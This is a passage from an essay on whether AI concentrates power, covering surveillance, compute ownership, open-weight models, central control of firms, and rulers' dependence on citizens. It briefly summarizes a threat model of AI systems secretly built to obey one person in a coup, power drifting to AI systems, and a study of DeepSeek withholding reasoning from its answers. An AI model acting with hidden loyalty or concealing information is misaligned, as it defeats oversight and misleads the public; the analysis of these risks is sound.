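Chinese security agencies signed 28,023 contracts with 1,095 facial-recognition companies in the period that Beraja and colleagues studied, and most of the buyers were local offices. Systems bought separately may not work together, so police in one city may not recognize a name on another city's list. AI makes it easier to match records that use different formats or spellings, but agencies may still be unwilling to share them, because the people who run a database gain influence from controlling it. Joining records also creates a larger target for thieves. In 2022, someone offered to sell what they said were Shanghai police records on a billion people.

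Encryption makes it more expensive to watch each person. If a government can get messages from a phone company for $1 a person, $10 million buys the messages of 10 million people. If the messages are encrypted from one phone to the other, the government may have to break into the phones. At $1,000 a phone, the same money covers only 10,000 people. Encryption may not protect a well-known dissident, but it can force a state to choose whom to watch, as the Stasi had to.

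Even with encryption, there is usually a record of who contacted whom and when, and AI that finds software flaws could make it cheaper to break into phones. Encryption also doesn't protect people from cameras in the street. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) covers the use of facial recognition at protests in Brazil and elsewhere. Leaving a phone at home doesn't prevent this, and protesters can hide their faces only where the police allow masks.

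Citizens can watch officials too. In Brazil, volunteers built a program called Rosie that searched the expense claims of members of Congress for suspicious payments. In 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used leaked phone and travel records to identify Russian security officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. Better AI would make both kinds of work easier. But the Brazilian volunteers needed a government that published its accounts and voters or prosecutors who would act on what they found. The Russian officers remained free, and Navalny died in prison in 2024.

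### Seeing and controlling

The East German government survived the 1953 uprising, which Soviet tanks put down, but fell in 1989, when the Stasi was much better informed. No Soviet tanks came the second time, and the Stasi's own officers, though heavily armed, did not resist when crowds occupied their offices. They knew from their files who their opponents were, but this did not make them willing to shoot, because years of economic decline and reform in the Soviet Union had left many of them unsure what they were defending.

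Surveillance by the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, did not persuade people to stay. Nearly 200,000 people left the country in 1960, and more than 150,000 left in the first seven and a half months of 1961, before the government built the Berlin Wall. In 1988, courts tried 2,572 people after Stasi investigations, 46% of them for illegal border crossing. The government also depended on walls, guards and courts to keep control.

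Information was most useful to the Stasi where it could act quietly. In the 1970s and 1980s, when arresting critics embarrassed the government abroad, the Stasi often damaged their reputations and careers instead, which it could do only because it knew so much about their lives. *The long-term costs of government surveillance*, by Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, used regional differences in the number of spies, including differences across administrative borders, and found that people in more heavily spied-on places still trusted one another less after German reunification. People who distrust their neighbours find it harder to act together against a ruler. AI surveillance might do less of this damage, since being watched by a camera does not involve betrayal by a friend, or more of it if fake accounts leave people unsure who is real.

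A government can also influence people without watching them individually. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited the Chinese model DeepSeek with 646 politically sensitive questions, comparing the reasoning the model wrote before answering with its final answers. Sensitive material in the reasoning was often missing from the answers. The study shows that a widely used model can restrict what people learn, even in other countries. It does not measure whether users believed the answers or changed their behavior.

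### Firmer rule or wider rule

Surveillance helps whoever receives the reports. The Stasi reported to the ruling party's leaders rather than to government ministers. It also watched judges and prosecutors and could block appointments to the posts that handled its cases. Its work therefore concentrated power within the state as well as over the population. A similar shift could happen more slowly in a democracy. Privacy International found that even when governments such as Britain's regulate AI, they exempt intelligence agencies from many of the rules, which leaves parliaments and courts less able to see what the agencies do.

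It is much less certain whether surveillance also lets one state rule more territory. In principle it could, because large states have trouble supervising distant officials. The king in the earlier example lost the work of 5 of his 20 officials because they had to watch the others. If software did the watching, all 20 could govern districts, and ruling a larger kingdom would no longer leave him worse off. Automatic translation would help him govern people whose language his officials did not speak, and a conqueror could use facial recognition to find resistance members.

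None of these studies tested whether AI surveillance helps a state gain new territory. The studies of China compare places that Beijing already governed, and the studies of exports follow governments that bought tools to use at home. Some of the operations Anthropic described crossed borders, but they targeted exiles in countries where the government responsible could not collect taxes or make arrests. Cameras also need electricity, networks and repairs, so a state usually has to hold a place before it can watch it closely. Unlike iron and cavalry, which helped rulers take land from their neighbours, AI surveillance has so far mostly helped rulers keep what they already had.

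## Economies of scale in building and using AI

Most governments that use AI to watch people, and most companies that use AI, rely on models that someone else built, so power over AI depends partly on how many organizations can make it. Whether large organizations gain more than small ones from using AI is a separate question. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large passenger jets, but hundreds of airlines fly them. Many companies made barcode scanners, by contrast, but big retail chains gained the most from using them.

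### The cost of staying at the front

A developer pays for research and training once and can then copy the model for almost nothing, but serving each customer still costs money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If a company's costs divide the same way, doubling its customers cuts the cost per customer by a quarter, and no amount of growth can cut it by more than half.

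The most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. But developers spend most of their money working out what to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final training of models it released.

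Spending has risen steeply since then. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had $16.3 billion in revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

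A fast-growing market may not attract many new competitors, as the economist John Sutton explained in the 1990s. Suppose a market yields 10 units of profit a year and each company must spend 2 on research to keep up. The market then has room for five companies. If it grows to 100 and research still costs 2, there is room for fifty. But if customers want the best product and research improves it, the leaders may raise their spending to 20, and there is still room for only five.

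AI has followed this pattern so far. Interconnects AI counts four substantive providers of closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that five leading developers used in December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
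| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had less than three times as much computing power as the developer in fifth place, and may not have been first. The leading laboratories also don't use most of the world's AI computing power. Companies with weaker models use some of it, as do image generators, recommendation systems and people running open-weight models. But Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the industry in 2025. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled that year, while the total computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that difference lasts, the leaders' share will grow.

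A handful of people could control each of five competing laboratories, so counting laboratories doesn't show how widely control is spread. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust meant to protect the company's mission.

### Who owns the computers

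OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, mostly from a few much larger companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power manufacturers have sold since 2022.

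Few others could afford to join the largest cloud companies, which expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that a single site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion in capital. It also found that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

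The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Google designs about three-quarters of its own computing power, but the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Nvidia also depends on them, since four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Google's chips have started to give Nvidia more competition. Broadcom helps to produce Google's chips, and the total computing power of its shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

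These companies can check one another, because each needs something that another controls. Google, for example, rents computers to Anthropic while competing with it. But a government can control a few suppliers more easily than many. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, and could hardly have done so if hundreds of factories around the world made them. Concentration among companies can therefore add to the power of the states where those companies operate.

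### How long a lead lasts

In 2024 Epoch AI predicted that by 2027 the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion, so only the best-funded organizations could afford them. Many people conclude that a few companies will control AI. Others reply that a lead is worth little if competitors can soon copy the leading model and give the copy away.

Falling prices support the reply. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, work that costs $1 today would cost 11 cents in a year. Total spending keeps rising because people use much more AI as it gets cheaper.

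Open-weight models have also stayed fairly close behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon Ergo was 175. Between releases the gap grows by a day every day, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind in early December.

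How far open models trail the leading ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public scores may understate the gap. The gap in hacking also seems wider than the three or four months that general scores suggest. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months for a model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier ones.

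Followers can catch up cheaply because they don't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $4.5 billion that didn't go on final training, and a competitor who already knew what worked could in principle have skipped much of that spending. Followers can also train their models on the answers a leader's model gives. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes federal investigations that found major Chinese developers doing this through fraudulent accounts. The committees think much of China's apparent progress comes from copying. But they were arguing for American alternatives, and Chinese laboratories have published important methods of their own, so it is hard to tell how much of the laboratories' progress comes from copying.

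If the leaders kept their best models to themselves, followers who rely on copying would learn less from them. Outsiders might not notice the gap widening, because they can compare only the models that companies release.

Rising development costs and fast copying can occur together and make new models unprofitable. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month, after running costs, until a free model matches it. If the free model arrives after six months, the developer makes $1 billion, but if it arrives after four, the developer loses $1 billion and may not try again. Copying then keeps the leader from growing rich, but it could also leave fewer companies willing to pay for the next advance.

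So far the lead has been worth paying for. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while open-weight models were only months behind. Interconnects AI suggests that the price of a task collapses once an open model can do it, but by then the best closed models can do more valuable tasks. This could change if progress slows and customers find that last year's model is good enough. AI that speeds up AI research could instead lengthen the lead.

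### What a free model still needs

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models on a large scale. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen that help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another version summarizes about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies say they have paid the developers nothing. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the companies chose these models for being cheap, easy to adapt and good enough.

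It is unclear how long developers will keep giving away models that cost so much to make. The House committees say that state funds and subsidized computing help Chinese companies bear heavy losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company that relies on a downloaded copy has no right to the next version. Switching to another model also takes time. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months.

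Users also need hardware to run a free model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least 13 of them. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that, but few households could.

Running a model is also cheaper at scale. Suppose a set of chips costs $100 a day and can answer 100,000 questions in that time. A provider that keeps the chips busy pays a tenth of a cent per question, but a small firm with 1,000 questions a day pays 10 cents. The small firm will usually do better to rent, and most of the computers for rent belong to the same few companies. Open weights therefore weaken model developers more than hardware owners. Data centres are also the part of the system that governments can easily find, as armed groups in Congo could easily find coltan.

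Small open-weight models are the main exception, since some run on a laptop or a phone. They give people real independence for tasks such as translation and drafting, but they matter less in a contest where the stronger model wins.

### What a head office cannot know

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy. Friedrich Hayek answered in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could have that information. Much of it is what particular people know about their own surroundings, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty. Much of it goes out of date within hours, and people can't put some of it into words. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions. Prices let them coordinate without a planner. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and everyone who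 uses tin saves it without needing to know why it is scarce.

The same argument helps explain why a single company doesn't run every shop. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), AI weakens this argument in two ways. AI can turn what local people know into data that a company can move and copy, and it lets a head office use far more data than human managers could read.

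Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond had earlier studied a software company where knowledge moved in this way. The company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant trained on past conversations, including those of its best agents. Agents with the assistant solved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and new agents gained the most. The company could teach beginners some of what its best agents knew without asking those agents to explain it.

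### When central ownership pays

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model has a headquarters and two managers, each of whom runs a café. All three decide how much effort to put in before they divide the proceeds. No contract can specify effort, so people try harder when they expect to keep more of what their effort produces. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the model to work out whether total output is higher when headquarters owns the cafés or when the managers do.

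Headquarters and the two managers each receive a share of the proceeds equal to what they add, averaged over the six orders in which the three could join the business. In three of these orders, a given manager joins before headquarters and gets credit only for what she could do alone. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other two, she joins last, when the group has everything it needs regardless of who owns it.

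Suppose a little more effort by a manager adds 1 unit when she works with headquarters and her own café. If headquarters controls both cafés and coordinates them, the same effort adds λ units. If the manager owns her café and works alone, it adds α units, where α is between 0 and 1. Leaving out the two orders in which ownership makes no difference, her reward for the effort is:

- under central ownership: λ/6
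- under local ownership: 1/6 + α/2

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership then produces more in total.

| What a manager can achieve alone (α) | Coordination gain that guarantees an advantage for central ownership (λ) |
|---|---|
| 0 | Above 1 |
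| 0.1 | Above 1.3 |
| 0.5 | Above 2.5 |
| 1 | Above 4 |

Central ownership can also win below the threshold, if the effort of headquarters matters much more than that of the managers.

The model matches Hayek's case when a café is useless without its manager's knowledge and nobody can transfer that knowledge. Headquarters may own both cafés, but with only one manager present it can run only one. The manager's reward then no longer includes the coordination gain, and local ownership always produces more. If AI can record what the managers know, headquarters can coordinate both cafés and the threshold applies again.

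A larger version of the model limits how many cafés headquarters can keep track of. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can handle *K*, central ownership is better if:

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.1, the threshold is 5.5 if headquarters can handle 20 cafés, 2.2 if it can handle 50, and 1.1 if it can handle all 100. Better AI lets headquarters handle more cafés, so central ownership becomes worthwhile with much smaller gains from coordination.

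But AI could also raise α. A café owner with a good AI assistant might do the accounts, advertising and purchasing that once made it worth joining a chain. If α rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold in the two-café model would almost double. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that know-how could also move from headquarters to the managers, but they expect central ownership to keep its advantage where coordination matters a lot.

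The model also assumes that managers can cooperate only through headquarters. This is often realistic, because ten cafés need only ten links to a head office but 45 agreements to deal with one another in pairs. If AI agents could easily negotiate and monitor those 45 agreements, independent cafés might get much of the gain from coordination without a common owner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for real companies, so the model shows what the outcome depends on but can't predict it.

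### Cookies, warehouses and small shops

Companies used computers to move decisions to head offices long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to decide when each shop should mix dough, which cookies it should bake and when it should hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." From 1987 Walmart linked its shops by satellite to headquarters, where managers decided what each shop would stock.

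Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that American retailers with fewer than 100 employees made more than half of retail sales in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have more than 40%. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Companies that invested heavily in information technology grew more.

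This evidence agrees with the model but doesn't test it closely. Cheap imports, lower transport costs and weak competition policy also helped large chains. Most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains spreading to new places, so a shopper in one town may have as many shops to choose from as before, though with fewer independent owners among them. Nearly all the evidence also predates AI that a small firm can rent for $20 a month.

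Tania Babina and colleagues measured American companies' investment in AI in the 2010s by how many AI specialists they employed. Companies that invested more grew faster, the growth came mainly among firms that were already large, and their industries became more concentrated. Using AI then required a company to hire scarce experts and collect its own data, but a small firm can now use a general model without doing either.

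Large firms have still adopted AI sooner. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 41% of EU companies with at least 250 employees used AI in 2024, compared with 11% of those with 10 to 49. In 2025 the figures were 55% and 17%. The gap widened from 30 to 38 percentage points, but AI use grew proportionally faster among small companies, so the ratio between the two rates fell from 3.7 to 3.2. These surveys count a firm that occasionally drafts an email with AI the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

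Access doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom received an AI adviser. On average, it made no difference to their results. Owners who had been doing well did better with it, while those who had been doing badly did worse, partly because the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. Cheap AI may therefore widen the gaps among small firms as well as help some of them compete with large ones.

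Headcount may become a poor measure of a company's size. Firms that invested heavily in information technology grew mainly in sales, not staff, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has predicted one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Thousands of such companies would mean many independent owners, although each would need almost nobody's consent to act. If each industry had only one such company, power would be concentrated both because there were few owners and because those owners needed so few people's consent.

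### Why some decisions may stay local

Even with very capable AI, some decisions would be better made locally. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that models learn common cases better than rare ones, and that people still read faces and handle objects better than AI in some settings. A local system can also react faster than a distant one, which matters in share trading and combat. And because nobody can foresee every situation, the person or AI at the scene may need authority to act. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these advantages to shrink as AI improves, though local decisions may work better during periods of rapid change.

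Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that knowledge of how to use AI is hard to centralize because people create it as they work. Cancer doctors, for example, learn how to use AI in treatment by using it on patients and seeing what happens. A company can copy last year's lessons from their records, but central control would still lag behind what the doctors are learning now unless the AI itself treated the patients or learned from each case as quickly as the doctors did.

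Laws can also keep decisions local when central control would be cheaper. Governments can block mergers, require companies to let customers take their data elsewhere, or insist that a doctor or pilot make the final decision. Cosmos Institute accepts that a handful of laboratories will make the strongest models, but looks for checks among the people who use them. A medical licensing body could refuse to approve an unsafe tool, and an insurer could charge more to clinics that rely on it. A laboratory would then have to satisfy many separate institutions, which would be harder than winning over one regulator.

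Such bodies have interests of their own. Taxi drivers asked to judge a driverless car might call it unsafe because it threatens their jobs. Their refusal, like the Tiv's, also matters only while others need them. A company that could treat patients without doctors would need only the government's permission.

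## Whether rulers would still need the people they rule

A government relies on soldiers and police to enforce its orders, officials to carry them out, workers to produce wealth, and taxpayers to hand over part of it. Any of these groups can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but their special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Rulers may share power partly to avoid such refusals. If AI could do the work of all four groups, rulers would lose that reason to share power.

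How much a ruler loses when people refuse to cooperate depends on what he could get without them. Suppose workers bring a ruler 100 units a year, and machines could bring in 20 without them. He would lose 80 in a general strike, so he would give up almost that much to prevent one. If machines could bring in 90, he would lose only 10. The workers may be as productive as before, but they have lost most of their bargaining power.

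If AI replaces a ruler's workers but not his soldiers, the soldiers can still bring him down. But he can satisfy 20,000 soldiers more easily than 20 million workers, so power could become concentrated long before he could rule without anyone's help.

### A curse, a drift and a coup

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and companies look after people who bring them taxes or profits, or who can threaten their hold on power. A government that taxes wages gains from schools, roads and fair courts because they make its people more productive. If most of its income came from AI, spending on them would bring it little return. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have less reason to pay for them.

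Drago and Laine compare the effect of AI to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments in countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. They expect AI to be worse because it keeps improving and could take over the work of running the army and the ministries. Rulers with oil wealth still need people for that work, and they have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out.

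*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that rulers could stop needing the people they rule without any ruler wanting this to happen. People influence governments by voting, but also because governments depend on their work. Governments would gradually replace that work with AI to save money, keep up with rival states and avoid officials who form factions. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft and explain laws. Eventually even the leaders might lose control, and power would pass to AI systems instead of a few people.

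Kulveit and colleagues also warn that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could backfire. People could live without jobs, but they would depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), describes a faster route. A head of state or the head of an AI company might seize power with AI systems that obey one person, perhaps because someone had secretly built that loyalty into them. AI would have to replace only the soldiers and officials who could stop the coup by refusing to take part, so it could happen while most people still had jobs and paid taxes.

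All three versions assume that people have power because rulers need them. But slave owners needed slaves, and that did not make the slaves free. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people and made labour scarce across the continent. Peasants in much of western Europe gained freedom, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later tied their peasants more firmly to the land. Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what the ruler needs, by leaving, hiding it or refusing together. Today's democracies also pay pensions to people who no longer work or fight. These people can vote, so the argument is incomplete without an explanation of how their votes would stop counting.

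### States that live on oil

Oil states are the closest test, because oil can bring a government a large income from the work of few people. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He found that countries relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after adjusting for income and other differences. He suggested that their rulers kept taxes low, bought support and paid for strong security forces. Oil wealth also did less to move people into educated, specialized jobs than other growth did, and such jobs might lead people to demand a say in government.

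But oil may not be the cause of autocracy. A country with corrupt courts may attract few businesses except oil companies, and the same people who corrupted the courts may keep it autocratic. It would then rely on oil and lack democracy even if neither caused the other. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) tried to remove the effect of such lasting differences between countries by following each country over time, with some records going back to 1800.

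They first looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose in only eight of them. The two rose together in 19, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Their main statistical model covered 163 countries up to 2006 and accounted for lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year. If anything, it showed that more oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

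Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. One objection was that a country's own past is a poor guide to how it would have done without oil. Oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil democratized further and faster, so oil may still have held the oil states back.

The other objection was that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite puts governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974. Oil production was also low in earlier decades, with no country producing even $100 of oil per person before 1918 and only four doing so in 1949.

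The political effect of oil seems to have changed soon afterwards. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil democratized at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it democratized at more than twice the rate of those with at least $100 of oil income per person. With the threshold at $500, their rate was five times as high. Andersen and Ross also found that oil held democracy back when they used Haber and Menaldo's model but allowed the effect of oil to change in the early 1980s.

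The effect was fairly small. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the increase came in 1980, or 4.7 points if it came in 1984. In oil countries after 1984, oil explained only about 3% of the variation in democracy over time. This may be an underestimate, because the model combined autocracies with democracies, and other studies found that oil helps autocracies last but does not, on average, harm democracies.

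Andersen and Ross could not prove that government control of the profits was responsible, because records of when each country took over its oil were too poor and much else changed around 1980. In *The Institutions Curse* (2016), Menaldo argued that causation often runs the other way, with weak governments turning to oil because they cannot collect other taxes. Even so, Andersen and Ross give good reason to think that oil has helped autocracies survive ever since governments gained control of the income. This is consistent with the link between external revenue and autocracy in ancient polities.

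For AI, this suggests that who owns the income matters more than how large it is. Most AI profits now go to private companies, much as oil profits once did. A country that rents AI from American companies may lose wages and gain little revenue, so its government could become poorer and still depend on its people as much as before.

Oil rulers have also treated their people differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per thousand. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine discuss, argue that rulers who feared a revolt spent more on welfare, and Oman's sultan came to power in 1970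 during a rebellion.

Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect plots early and put down uprisings with drones. A ruler who grants welfare out of fear can take it back once the danger passes. Omanis became much healthier, but their sultan kept nearly all the power.

### What Norway and Botswana had first

Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources Curse or Blessing*, names Norway and Botswana as countries that have done well from natural wealth. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil in 1969. Voters and judges could therefore influence what the government did with the money.

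Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries when it became independent in 1966, a year before prospectors found its first big diamond deposit. But its chiefs had long held public assemblies, called *kgotla*, where ordinary men could criticize them, and British rule had left these largely intact. In *An African Success Story* (2003), Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson argue that these assemblies helped restrain the new government. Many of its leaders also owned cattle, so they gained from secure property and good access to markets. In 1967 they moved mineral rights from the chiefdoms to the national government, which kept the chiefdoms from fighting over the diamonds. One party won every election until 2024, when it lost and gave up power peacefully.

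Botswana is a weaker counterexample than Norway, because studies that link oil to autocracy generally find no such link for other minerals. Still, both countries had ways to restrain their leaders before the money arrived. Drago and Laine cite research across countries which found that most became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

That is encouraging for the United States and other democracies with large AI industries. But Norway still gets about 70% of its state revenue from other sources, and its government needs Norwegians as soldiers, officials and oil workers, so its institutions have never had to restrain a government that could do without its people.

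### Mass armies and the vote

Oil revenue can replace taxes, but a government with oil still needs soldiers. If governments give people rights because they depend on them, they should have given more rights when they needed larger armies. Kulveit and colleagues, citing Charles Tilly, treat this as part of how modern states developed, but they don't test it.

Several governments linked the vote to military service. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote". Nearly all Swedish men gained the vote in 1909. In Britain, about 60% of men could vote before the First World War. The government began conscription in 1916, and in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from 19. The same law barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. In 1917 Canada's government, seeking support for conscription,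 gave the vote to soldiers' wives, mothers and sisters and took it away from many immigrants born in enemy countries.

Many other soldiers gained no political rights in return for serving. France recruited about 170,000 West Africans for the First World War, but guaranteed citizenship only to people from four towns in Senegal. The Soviet Union mobilized more than 30 million people in the Second World War without allowing a free election. Countries also extended the vote without raising mass armies, as New Zealand did for women in 1893.

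In Europe, the end of the First World War also brought a wave of revolutions, so it is hard to tell whether governments extended the vote out of gratitude to soldiers or fear of revolt. The political scientist Adam Przeworski studied extensions of the vote around the world. He linked extensions to poorer men mainly with unrest, and extensions to women mainly with competition between parties. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found clearer evidence of a bargain over taxes. Countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not. Mass armies probably strengthened ordinary people's claims, but how much they widened the vote is uncertain.

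Rights gained through military service did not always last. About 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union in the American Civil War, and in 1870 the Constitution barred states from denying men the vote because of race. Southern states still took the vote from most Black men over the following decades. By contrast, Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took votes away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers. But both governments still needed those people as workers and taxpayers, so these cases do not show what would happen if a government did not need its people at all.

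Factory workers may have gained power in a similar way. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research by the political scientist Sam van Noort, who argues that manufacturing jobs make mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. A strike at a few large factories can stop a lot of production. Automation would weaken this power even if the displaced workers found other jobs that paid as well.

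### The fear that governments will become too weak

Samuel Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, had earlier argued in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that AI might weaken governments in free countries. He expected people and companies to adopt AI much faster than governments would, giving them far better tools than courts, regulators and police had.

Hammond thinks legal rights could widen the gap. Suppose AI could detect lies almost perfectly. The US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves, so a prosecutor might be unable to use the technology. But an employer could secretly run it on a recording of a job interview, and a ban would be hard to enforce. Private organizations might then do much of the monitoring that the law forbids the state to do, and some might begin to keep order themselves.

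A weak government would not necessarily leave people freer. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, where local governments are powerful within a strong legal order, with Afghanistan, where a weak state gave the Taliban an opening to provide order by force. He also expects governments that feel threatened by AI to be tempted by harsh controls, so weakness could lead to despotism.

History only partly supports Hammond's forecast. He cites Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso's study of the US government between 1817 and 1905, which found that railways and the telegraph helped the federal bureaucracy grow because politicians could more easily supervise distant officials. If AI also makes supervision easier, governments might expand. Hammond's forecast therefore depends on governments being slow to use AI.

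### The narrow corridor

These opposite fears fit a single model. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty lasts only where the state and society are both strong and roughly balanced. They call the state "Leviathan," after Hobbes. A despotic Leviathan dominates society, while an absent one cannot keep order or protect anyone. The corridor is the space between these extremes, where state and society keep growing stronger to match each other.

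*The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) had already set out the mathematics. In its model, rulers and citizens decide in each period how much to invest in their own strength. Rulers might build a tax office, and citizens might form unions or local associations. The stronger side gets more of what the country produces. As in Hirshleifer's second formula for conflict, the result depends on the difference between the two sides' strength.

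In a simplified version, the two sides compete for 100 units, with *k* at 0.1, and each extra unit of strength costs 1.

| Gap in strength | Gain to either side from one more unit of strength |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 2.5 |
| 10 | About 2 |
| 20 | About 1 |
| 30 | About 0.5 |

If the gap in strength between state and society is below about 20, both sides keep investing because each extra unit of investment returns more than they put in. If the gap is much larger, the weaker side gives up because it has little hope of catching up, and the stronger side relaxes because it faces no challenge. In the full model, a very weak side must also put in more to gain the same strength, which makes recovery harder. The result is a strong state with a strong society, a despotic state, or a weak state. Acemoglu and Robinson show that this also holds when players look ahead, as long as they value the present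 sufficiently more than the future.

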